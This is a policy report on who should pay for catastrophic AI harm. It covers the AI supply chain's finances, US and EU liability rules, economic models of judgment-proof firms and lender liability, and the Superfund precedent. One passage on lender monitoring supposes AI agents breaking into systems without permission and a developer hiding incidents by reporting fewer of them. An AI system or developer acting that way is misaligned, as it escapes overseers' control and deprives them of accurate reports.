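# Extending Liability for Catastrophic AI Harm Beyond the Developer

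## What each company in the AI supply chain can pay, and who is liable now

Law and policy on liability for catastrophic AI harm determine who pays when an AI system causes death, injury or economic damage on a very large scale. For example, a terrorist might use a model to design a virus, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) might shut down part of a power grid. Victims would normally seek compensation first from the company that trained the model. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

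A large enough disaster would cost more than any developer owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Its victims go partly unpaid, and it has less reason to prevent harm it won't fully pay for. Extending liability could address this by making companies that supply, finance or later buy the developer pay what it cannot. The United States did something similar for toxic waste in 1980 with Superfund, under which lenders, parent companies and later owners of polluted land had to pay for cleanup. Whether this would work for AI depends first on those companies' assets and existing liabilities.

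### The supply chain and its overlaps

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Cloud hosts buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centers and rent out the computing capacity. Together, the chip companies and data-center companies are the compute providers. A developer rents capacity for months to train a model and keeps renting it afterwards, because each answer the model gives a customer also takes computing power.

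The deployer comes next in the chain and puts the finished model into use. A bank that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model is a deployer, and so is a developer that runs its own chatbot. The user is the person who gives the system instructions. Investors, lenders and insurers supply money from outside the chain. Investors buy shares, and some lenders are secured, which means they can take specified property, such as chips, if the borrower does not repay. Insurers cover certain losses for a premium.

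Most of the largest companies in this chain have more than one role. Google designs its own AI chips, rents them out through its cloud business, trains the Gemini models, builds them into its search engine and owns part of Anthropic, a rival developer. Amazon also designs chips, trains models and owns a stake in Anthropic, and its cloud business has infrastructure and chip supply deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters $3 Trillion Club as AI, Cloud Growth Power Rally* (2026). Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, hosts its models and deploys them in office software. SpaceX owns the developer xAI and also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). A law that named only "cloud hosts" would therefore apply to several of the same companies as a law that named only "investors".

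The market values below come from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026). OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so its figure is the valuation at which it reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

| Company | Main roles | Value, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud host, chip designer, developer, deployer, investor | $3.7 trillion |
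| Nvidia | Chip designer, investor | $3.5 trillion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Cloud host, chip designer, developer, deployer, investor | $3.3 trillion |
| Amazon | Cloud host, chip designer, developer, deployer, investor | $2.8 trillion |
| SpaceX | Developer, compute provider | $1.9 trillion |
| Anthropic | Developer, deployer | $1.8 trillion |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturer | $1.7 trillion |
| OpenAI | Developer, deployer | $1.25 trillion |

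### Possible losses and the money to meet them

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) compares the possible size of an AI catastrophe with two past disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage in 2005, and an attacker who used AI against infrastructure might do worse. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone spread a deadlier virus. Neither figure is a forecast, and the second is higher than what a court would award. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers calculated it in 2020 by adding lost output to a money value for deaths, lasting illness and mental distress, but US courts seldom make a defendant compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost revenue when customers stay at home.

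Friedman judged in October 2025 that no AI company was likely to be able to cover damage of this magnitude alone. For a loss the size of Katrina, Anthropic's finances have since overtaken that judgment, at least on paper. The prospectus that the company filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Tully's reading. The share sale in November brought in another $81.3 billion, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That makes about $203 billion, or roughly one and a half Katrinas. It is a little over 1 percent of the COVID figure. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, starts from a slightly higher cash figure of $131 billion.)

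Current income adds less to what Anthropic can pay than its sales growth suggests. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). It reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. But Anthropic spends most of that money. Free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, was about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year. At that rate, the company would need about 18 years to pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. The $104 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months understates its ability to pay, because much of it was an accounting charge that arose when notes convertible into Anthropic shares rose in value.

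Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers matter more. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, of which Anthropic must pay 70 percent, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. The payments are due over years, so they do not make the company insolvent today. But Anthropic would still owe them if a catastrophe drove away its customers. In a US bankruptcy, a supplier's claim for a broken contract generally ranks equally with an injured person's claim for damages, so the cloud hosts and the victims would be paid from the same assets.

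OpenAI, which is private, discloses less. It had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Sales have picked up since, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which cites a person familiar with what the company told investors. A developer that runs at a loss pays damages out of money it has raised, so how much it can pay depends on how long after its last funding round the disaster happens.

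Big cloud companies such as Alphabet and Amazon could pay a Katrina-sized judgment over a few years and remain in business. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was about $400 billion, Amazon's was above $700 billion, and both made large profits.

The trillions in the table are market values, not cash the companies hold. Market value is the price investors put on a company's future profits, and it can change quickly. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its market value rose from about $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $2.01 trillion before noon, then fell to $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). After an AI disaster, the shares of every company connected with it would probably fall, just when victims needed the money. Market value is still a rough upper limit on what a company can pay, because the creditors of a bankrupt company can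 receive its shares in place of cash.

On that generous measure, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon are together worth $13.3 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI bring the total to about $16.4 trillion, almost exactly the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States, but raising that sum would mean selling every share in all six companies at normal prices. Extending liability therefore cannot secure full payment for the worst cases. It could help pay for harms between around $200 billion, where Anthropic's cash runs out, and perhaps a few trillion.

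### The rules that decide who pays

Victims can collect this money only if the law makes the company that holds it liable. Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer therefore owes nothing, however great the harm, if a court finds that it tested its model with reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful.

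When more than one party is liable, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any of them. Whoever pays must then recover the others' shares through a claim for contribution. Suppose a court finds a developer responsible for 90 percent of a $500 billion loss and a cloud host for 10 percent, and the developer can pay only $200 billion. Under this rule, the host owes the remaining $300 billion, and its contribution claim against the bankrupt developer is worth little. If each company owed only its own share, the host would pay $50 billion and $250 billion of the victims' losses would go unpaid. For a wealthy company with a minor role in the harm, the choice between these rules can matter more than the finding of fault itself.

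Limited liability, by contrast, means that a company's shareholders can lose only what they put in. Amazon could lose its entire stake in Anthropic, but victims could not claim Amazon's other assets simply because it held shares. The same rule normally protects a parent company whose subsidiary loses in court. Courts rarely make exceptions, chiefly for owners who abuse the corporate form. Similarly, a loan does not by itself make the lender liable, and an insurer owes only what its policy covers.

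### Who can be liable in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI harm, so victims rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts mostly make. In a negligence case, victims must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused their injury by doing so. Causation is hard to prove when a criminal used the model, because courts often treat a third party's deliberate crime as the real cause unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Product liability law allows strict liability claims, which don't require proof of negligence, for some defects, but judges have disagreed for decades about whether software is a product.

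Developers, deployers and users are all plausible defendants under these rules. Chip makers and cloud hosts are less plausible ones, because under the usual American rule the supplier of a sound component is not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. That exception can expose a supplier to a lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit over a teenager's death to proceed against both the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google, which the family alleged had contributed technology to the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claim against Google never reached a jury.

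The Trump administration is relying on this existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue it would be more effective than new rules. President Trump has also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned developers to report incidents at once and to "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for this purpose, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether users share responsibility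 for what they tell a model to do. Cloud hosts and lenders have little basis for planning because the policy depends on liability but leaves open who is liable.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Even if suing becomes easier, a plaintiff who wins against a developer that can't pay the full damages will collect only what the developer has.

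U.S. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking express promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable for defects that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would ordinarily be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

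The deployer may owe everything the developer would have owed if the developer is not a party to the case because it is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. Under the bill's special rule, a deployer can have the case against it dismissed only if the developer is before the court and is neither insolvent nor "otherwise unable to satisfy any likely judgment". The deployer must also not have modified or misused the AI system itself.

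The bill already extends liability beyond the developer when the developer's money runs out, but its drafting leaves a gap that would matter in a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $200 billion and faces a likely judgment of $400 billion. The deployer stays in the case because the developer can appear in court but cannot satisfy the judgment. However, the clause that makes the deployer stand in for the developer applies when the developer is *not* a party. The bill's provision on joint fault does not close the gap either, since it makes each company jointly and severally liable only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". A court would have to decide who owed the remaining $200 billion. A deployer that paid for the developer could claim the money back, including legal fees, but an insolvent developer could repay little of it.

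The U.S. Senate bill's choice of deployers as the second payer is also odd, because they are the developer's customers and many of them own far less than the developer does. Most of the wealth in the table belongs to companies on the supply side, but the bill does not name compute providers, investors, lenders or insurers. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for itself or for use by a third party. That could still cover a cloud host that runs a model on its customers' behalf, though probably not one that only rents out machines. "Developer" includes anyone who owns the system for its own or others' use, so a company that bought a failed developer's model might become liable as a developer. If the developer was operating the system itself when the harm occurred, it was also the deployer, and there may be no second company to pay.

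An Illinois bill reported in the press in 2026 would instead limit developers' liability for mass harm. The Senate bill would probably override such a limit, because it displaces conflicting state law but lets states add stronger protections. The Senate bill's own prospects are uncertain because it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers, as Stan noted.

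### Who can be liable in the European Union

EU law covers the AI supply chain more explicitly than US law does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. The new rules treat software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court may presume the defect or the link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

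More than one company can be liable to the same victim. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component if the manufacturer controlled or authorized its integration and the component made the whole product defective. Components can be intangible, and they include "related services", which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions. A developer whose model runs inside another company's product can therefore be liable as a component maker, and a cloud host might be supplying a related service. The host would be liable only if its service were itself defective, and a data center that ran a dangerous model correctly is not obviously defective. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU are also liable.

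Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Businesses that lost income in a blackout would have to rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease AI claims under national fault rules, but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive does, however, remove an option that let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at €70 million or more. Damages from a catastrophe would have reached such a cap very quickly.

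Where several companies are liable under the directive, they are liable jointly and severally, so if one is insolvent, the others owe the victim its share. The directive does not extend liability to anyone else, such as a lender, an investor or a host with no defective component of its own, however little the manufacturer can pay. If all the liable companies are insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through existing schemes for particular sectors or new ones, preferably without public money.

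## Why a developer with limited assets takes too little care, and what a second payer changes

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard economic account of why a judgment-proof company takes too little care. A company that owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if it had caused only $30,000 of damage. The other $70,000 falls on the victim and gives the company no reason to be careful.

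### How limited assets reduce care

Shavell's model describes a company that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Call the cost of this care x, the probability of an accident p(x), and the harm from an accident H. More care always lowers the probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society bears the cost of care and also the expected harm, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by its size. The best level of care is therefore the one that minimizes

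x + p(x)H.

At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Now suppose that the company owns assets worth A and is strictly liable. It can't lose more than it has, so it minimizes

x + p(x) · min(A, H),

where min(A, H) means the smaller of the two amounts. If A is $5 billion and H is $200 billion, the company saves only 2.5 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents, and it stops spending on safety much too early. Shavell showed that a company with very few assets takes no care at all, and that above a certain point its care rises with its assets.

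Limited assets also distort the decision whether to take on a risky activity. The company goes ahead if its profit exceeds x + p(x)A, even if that profit is less than the full cost to everyone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. An AI developer makes a similar decision when it releases a model.

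### A worked example with three safety regimes

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives an example that fits this model. A developer with $5 billion of assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2 percent without precautions, and the developer can reduce it by choosing one of three safety regimes. The table applies Shavell's formulas to these figures and adds a richer developer for comparison. Each total is safety spending plus expected loss.

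| Safety regime | Spending | Risk | Total for society | Total for a developer with $5 billion | Total for a developer with $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $410 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $250 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $240 million |

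Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion in assets picks the basic regime because its total cost, $60 million, is the lowest. Society would prefer the comprehensive regime, which cuts the risk to a tenth of its level under the basic one. Moving from basic to comprehensive would reduce the expected harm to society by $1.8 billion, but it would cost the developer another $190 million and reduce its own expected losses by only $45 million.

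The developer's choice changes as it has more to lose. In millions of dollars, the advanced regime costs it 50 + 0.005A and the comprehensive regime costs it 200 + 0.001A, where A is the developer's assets. The comprehensive regime is cheaper once 0.004A exceeds 150, or when A passes $37.5 billion. So in this example, the law can get the best precautions by putting less than a fifth of the $200 billion at stake. That is partly because the developer has only a few options. If it could adjust its safety spending dollar by dollar, any shortfall in its assets would lead it to take somewhat less care.

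Anthropic's cash and short-term investments of about $203 billion are far above this threshold, so limited assets would give it no reason to skimp on safety if an accident would cost $200 billion. The problem returns with larger disasters. Suppose an accident would cost $10 trillion, and a fourth regime costing $2 billion would halve the remaining risk, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Spending the extra $1.8 billion would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion. But it would reduce the expected loss of a developer with $203 billion by only about $100 million, so the developer would decline. It would pay for the fourth regime only if it had more than $3.6 trillion to lose, almost 18 times as much.

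### Does negligence work better near insolvency?

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should hold developers to a negligence standard, partly because strict liability works badly when a developer faces insolvency. Negligence rewards care more, because a developer that takes enough care escapes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes it less likely that the developer will have to pay. Shavell proved a version of this in 1986, showing that some companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause will take proper care under negligence but too little under strict liability.

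The figures in the table support the argument only up to a point, because a developer with limited assets may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer with $5 billion can adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing, or choose the basic regime at a total cost of $60 million. It chooses the advanced regime, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability. A developer would need $8 billion to make that choice under strict liability, but only $4 billion under negligence.

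If courts instead require the comprehensive regime, the same developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected liability of $60 million, so it does not comply. It would comply only if it had more than $30 billion in assets, which is not much below the $37.5 billion threshold under strict liability. A negligence rule therefore improves this developer's conduct only when courts require less than the best precautions. A court that lowered the standard to suit poorer developers would also let rich ones spend only $50 million on precautions.

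The developer must also trust the jury. Once it sees a 40 percent chance that a jury would find it negligent despite adopting the advanced regime, that regime costs it $60 million in total and has no advantage over the basic one. Ramakrishnan accepts that the incentive depends on how closely the legal standard follows real reductions in risk. The experts Eastland interviewed found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, and jurors who have just lived through a catastrophe may not accept that the risk behind it was reasonable.

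Ramakrishnan's case is stronger for precautions that make a disaster smaller than for those that make it less likely. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find it not liable.

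Some economists doubt that negligence produces more care than strict liability. Shavell treated care as effort, but safety measures usually cost money, and victims can no longer collect money that was spent on safety. MacMinn (2002) showed in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability can then lead to more care than negligence. The correction is tiny in Ramakrishnan's example. A developer that spends $50 million on safety has $4.95 billion left to lose instead of $5 billion, which lowers its expected liability by $250,000 and changes none of its choices. The correction would matter more for a company that spent a large part of its assets on safety and still faced a high risk of an accident.

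Another dispute is whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that it does not cover dangers that no known precaution would have prevented, so a developer that took every known precaution would escape liability for a model it should not have released. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent, as courts have done with drugs too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for all the harm while many of the benefits went to other people.

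A negligence rule can discourage a developer from testing its models, since plaintiffs could use the results as evidence that it knew of a danger. Strict liability only partly solves this, as Ramakrishnan notes, because the same evidence can increase punitive damages. Under negligence, a careful developer also owes nothing for the harm it causes, so a lender or cloud host that must pay only what the developer owes but cannot afford would owe nothing either.

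### How making a lender liable can reduce care

When two companies can both pay, it often makes little difference which one the law charges, because they can shift the cost through the prices in their contracts. The economist Guillaume Pommey shows that it does matter when the company carrying out the risky activity might be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full. In Pommey's model, the regulator should then put the whole penalty on the party that hired that company. This suggests making a richer business partner pay as well when a company has limited assets, but Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that making a lender liable can cause more accidents.

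*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind this result. The lender cannot specify the borrower's precautions in a contract, so it can only vary the repayment according to whether an accident happens. An accident bankrupts the borrower. Lenders also compete, so each charges just enough to break even.

Suppose a company borrows $90 million for a project that will earn $150 million if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. The risk of an accident is 10 percent if the owner is careful and 20 percent otherwise, and being careful costs the owner $4.5 million in effort. If the lender expects care, it asks for $100 million back, since a 90 percent chance of $100 million is worth the $90 million it lent. The owner then keeps $50 million if there is no accident. Care makes that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, which is worth $5 million to the owner.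 This is more than the $4.5 million cost, so the owner takes care.

If the lender must pay victims $90 million after an accident, it loses another $9 million on average even with a careful borrower, so it needs a repayment of $110 million. The owner would then keep $40 million if there were no accident. A 10-point better chance of keeping that is worth only $4 million, less than the $4.5 million that care costs, so the owner stops taking care. The lender foresees this and raises the repayment to $135 million to cover the higher risk. The project still goes ahead, because the owner keeps $15 million if there is no accident. Victims now receive $90 million after an accident instead of nothing, but accidents are twice as likely.

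The lender's liability weakens the owner's incentive to take care because the owner pays for it only when there is no accident. After an accident, the owner has nothing left. A smaller liability would weaken the incentive less. In this example, the owner remains careful as long as the lender owes no more than $45 million. Pitchford likewise found that partial liability works best, and that requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money can prevent accidents equally well, though victims may receive less from the lender.

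In *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, Boyer and Laffont (1995) object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as fixed. A lender that faced liability would look for richer borrowers, and if it found an owner able to pay for the accident, the conflict between compensation and prevention would disappear. This criticism is fair for ordinary industrial accidents but applies less to AI catastrophes, because no developer could pay for the worst ones.

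### What a lender can see and demand

Pitchford's result depends on a lender that knows very little about the borrower's precautions and can do little to change them. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994) compares lenders with different information. If the bank can see both the company's profits and its precautions, making it fully liable leads to the right amount of lending and care. Without liability, even a bank that effectively controls the company may choose too little care, because it too escapes the cost of the accident when the company goes bankrupt.

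A bank that can see a company's precautions but not its profits lends too little under full liability, and partial liability works better. When the bank can see the profits but not the precautions, full liability stops too many worthwhile projects and still often fails to produce enough care. The bank cannot further penalize a bankrupt company, so it has to reward the owner for avoiding an accident, which reduces the bank's return. Sometimes the liability needed to make the bank offer this reward is so large that the bank won't lend at all. Boyer and Laffont suggest that the government would then have to subsidize the loan as well.

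Judge Phyllis Kravitch of a US federal appeals court reasoned in a Superfund ruling that banks facing liability would investigate how borrowers treated their waste, set loan terms to reflect the risk and insist on acceptable standards. Boyer and Laffont point out that this optimistic case for lender liability assumes the bank knows roughly as much as the borrower.

Bellon reports that Shavell (1997), Heyes (1996) and Balkenborg (2001) found that more liability leads to more care if the lender can dictate terms. Suppose the same $90 million loan comes from the only available lender, and care costs the owner $2.5 million. The lender could demand all $150 million of the project's earnings. The owner would then gain nothing from care, so the lender would collect 80 percent of the time, for an average of $120 million. To make the owner careful, the lender would have to leave the owner $25 million,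 which would reduce its average receipts to $112.5 million. Without liability, the lender therefore demands the full $150 million and accepts the higher risk.

If the lender must pay victims $90 million after an accident, those averages fall to $102 million with a careless owner and $103.5 million with a careful one. The lender now does better by reducing the repayment, and the risk halves. But if the liability rises above $225 million, the lender loses money either way and refuses the loan. Bellon likewise notes that the published results hold only if the liability or the probability of an accident is not too large.

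In a reply to critics, also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a lender's wealth and bargaining power can reduce the perverse effect. According to edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution*, some British banks expected to raise interest rates if they became liable for pollution, while others expected to lower them.

Real loan contracts also give lenders more tools than Pitchford's model does. Bellon describes loans that require borrowers to commission environmental audits, report incidents and clean up pollution. A lender can make short loans and refuse to renew them. Small accidents can also help a lender judge the risk of large ones. If minor spills don't bankrupt the borrower, the lender can charge more after a spill and less after a clean record, which in theory can produce the ideal level of care. This works only if the borrower can't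 hide small spills and the precautions that prevent them also prevent large ones.

AI developers might fail both tests. For example, a lender could charge a developer more each time its agents broke into a system without permission. The developer might respond by reporting fewer incidents, or by training its agents to avoid minor break-ins while doing nothing to prevent the theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

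The second payer, meaning a company that has to pay what the developer can't, doesn't have to be a lender. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2006) studies the more general case of a business partner that has a contract with the risky company. Extending liability to the partner can be worthwhile even when nobody can observe the company's precautions, depending on who has the bargaining power. Extending liability adds nothing if a regulator already controls the terms between the two companies.

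### When a second payer improves care

Across these models, a second payer reliably makes the developer take more care if it has enough to lose, can see the risk and can change what the developer does. Ramakrishnan's figures show why it needs all three, for example, if a cloud host must pay the $195 billion that a developer with $5 billion cannot.

If the host can see which safety regime the developer uses, it can charge the developer for the liability it expects to bear, which is $1,950 million under the basic regime, $975 million under the advanced one and $195 million under the comprehensive one. With this charge added to its own total in the table, the developer faces costs of $2,010 million, $1,050 million and $400 million. These equal the costs to society, so the developer chooses the comprehensive regime, where the total is lowest.

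A host that cannot tell the regimes apart has to charge the same fee for all of them. The developer still saves money by choosing the basic regime, so the host expects that choice and charges about $1.95 billion. The fee stops some releases that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, but it also stops good ones. A release worth $1 billion would be well worth making under the comprehensive regime, but the developer cannot prove to the host that it would use that regime. Shavell found the same pattern with compulsory liability insurance, which can correct the decision to take on a risky activity even when it weakens care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again found that the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care.

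The host must also have enough to lose. If it could lose only $2 billion, the two companies would have $7 billion at stake between them, and the basic regime would still be the cheapest for them jointly. They would need $37.5 billion at stake for that to change, so the host would have to have $32.5 billion to lose. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are all worth far more than that, but a small data-center company may not be.

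This creates a risk that companies with few assets will seek each other out. Boyd and Ingberman (1994), whose work Boyer and Laffont summarize, study manufacturers of dangerous products and the retailers that become liable when a manufacturer cannot pay. If all the retailers are similarly wealthy, they press manufacturers to invest more, which also improves safety. If some are poor, they may buy from poor manufacturers, because neither has much to lose and their prices can stay low. Rich retailers deal with rich manufacturers at higher prices. Joint and several liability strengthens this separation, because each rich retailer wants to avoid paying a poor one's share. In AI, a developer that found Microsoft's safety conditions too expensive might rent chips from a host with few assets, if such a host had enough of them.

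A second payer that sees a risk must also be able to act on it. It needs the right to impose conditions, charge more or stop service, and the developer must be unable to switch easily to someone less demanding. A host that has signed a multi-year, fixed-price contract, for example, cannot raise its price when the developer drops a precaution unless the contract allows it. Mendelson (2002) makes a similar argument about shareholders in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Under this proposal, a shareholder with the capacity to control a company would be liable for all the harm the company could not pay for, while small shareholders would keep their limited liability. Controlling shareholders usually know more about the company, have more influence over its managers and can gain more from its risks than small shareholders.

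Compensation is easier to achieve than better care. A second payer with money helps victims even if it knows nothing about AI, and a government might extend liability for that reason alone. But the government would have to accept the risk that accidents become more common, as they can in Pitchford's model.

### If limited assets are not the main problem

All of this assumes that a developer knows the risk and would take proper care if it had to pay for the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that other pressures also distort developers' decisions. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, finds that frontier developers are racing for market share and see the race as a matter of survival. Many have overconfident founders. Each company does too little safety research because it is expensive and benefits competitors. An accident at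 one company would also damage the reputation of all the others, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did across the nuclear industry, and the company responsible would bear only part of that damage.

These pressures can outweigh the effect of limited assets, because they apply even to a developer that could pay every claim. Suppose a developer in Ramakrishnan's example has $200 billion but believes every risk is a tenth of its true size. The comprehensive regime would seem to cost it $220 million in total and the advanced one $150 million, so it would choose the advanced regime and run five times the risk that society would want. Racing has the same effect, even on a developer that judges the risks correctly. If the comprehensive regime delayed a release and lost the developer $1 billion of profit to a rival, its total cost would rise to $1.4 billion, against $1.05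 billion for the advanced regime. The lost profit is hardly a cost to society, since the rival earns it instead.

If Trout is right, making more money available for damages would help victims but might do little to prevent accidents. The second payer's judgment and independence would matter more than its wealth. A lender that believed the developer's own optimistic forecasts would charge too little for the risk. An investor that expected to profit from winning the race, or a cloud host with a large stake in the developer, would share some of the developer's reasons to hurry. A company that dealt with several developers and owned none of them would be better placed, because it could demand the same precautions from all of them, so that no developer fell behind by being careful. It would also benefit if one developer's safety research made the others safer.

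Anthropic is a rough test case because its cash and short-term investments already exceed the loss in Ramakrishnan's example. If its precautions against a $200 billion accident are inadequate, limited assets cannot be the main reason, and adding a second payer just to increase the money at stake would not fix them. Safety rules that applied to every developer would address racing more directly. Ramakrishnan, who defends liability for negligence, also concludes that it is not enough and the government urgently needs to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before an accident.

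## How Superfund reached lenders, parent companies and later owners

Holding a second party liable can make a risky company more careful only if that party has some influence over the company. The US Superfund law, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), left courts to decide how much influence over a polluter would make a lender or parent company liable for its pollution. Judges, regulators and Congress changed that threshold several times over the next two decades.

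Congress passed the Superfund law, CERCLA, because old factories and dumps were leaking chemicals, and many of the companies responsible had closed or run out of money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks for the parties liable for a site and asks them to clean it up. If they refuse, it can do the work itself and sue them for the cost. Liable parties also owe damages for harm to natural resources. The law does not compensate people made ill by the pollution, so they have to sue under other laws.

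### Who is liable, and for how much

Suppose a paint factory paid a trucking company to take away drums of solvent in 1970. The trucking company chose a dump, and the dump's owner sold the land in 1990. If the drums are leaking today, the factory, the trucking company, the 1970 owner and the present owner are all liable. So is anyone else who operated the dump in 1970 or operates it now.

Liability is strict, so running the factory carefully is no defense. It is also retroactive, and courts have applied the law to waste that companies dumped legally long before 1980. Quentel (1992) explains in *EPA Issues Long-Awaited Lender Liability Rule* that courts also made liability joint and several when they could not divide the harm, which is common when chemicals from many companies mix in the same groundwater. The law offers few defenses. A defendant must show that an act of God, an act of war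 or, under strict conditions, an unrelated third party caused the contamination.

A party that pays more than its share can sue the others for contribution. Congress put this right in the law in 1986 and let judges divide the bill using the fair factors they think appropriate, such as how much waste each party sent and how toxic it was. Suppose EPA collects the whole $30 million cost of a cleanup from the paint factory. A judge then assigns 50 percent to the factory, 30 percent to the former owner and 20 percent to the trucking company, which is bankrupt. If the factory recovers only the former owner's $9 million, it bears $21 million. The judge can instead split the trucking company's $6 million between the factory and the former owner in proportion to their shares, so the factory bears $18.75 million and the former owner $11.25 million.

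The Supreme Court made it easier to avoid joint and several liability in *Burlington Northern* (2009). Two railroads had leased land in Arvin, California, to a chemical distributor that later became insolvent. The trial judge multiplied the railroads' share of the site's area (19 percent) by the share of the distributor's operating years that the lease covered (45 percent) and the share of the contamination that came from chemicals spilled on their land (two-thirds). The judge rounded the result up to 6 percent, increased it by half to allow for error, and held the railroads liable for 9 percent of the cleanup cost. The Supreme Court accepted this rough calculation, and most of the remaining cost fell on the federal and state governments.

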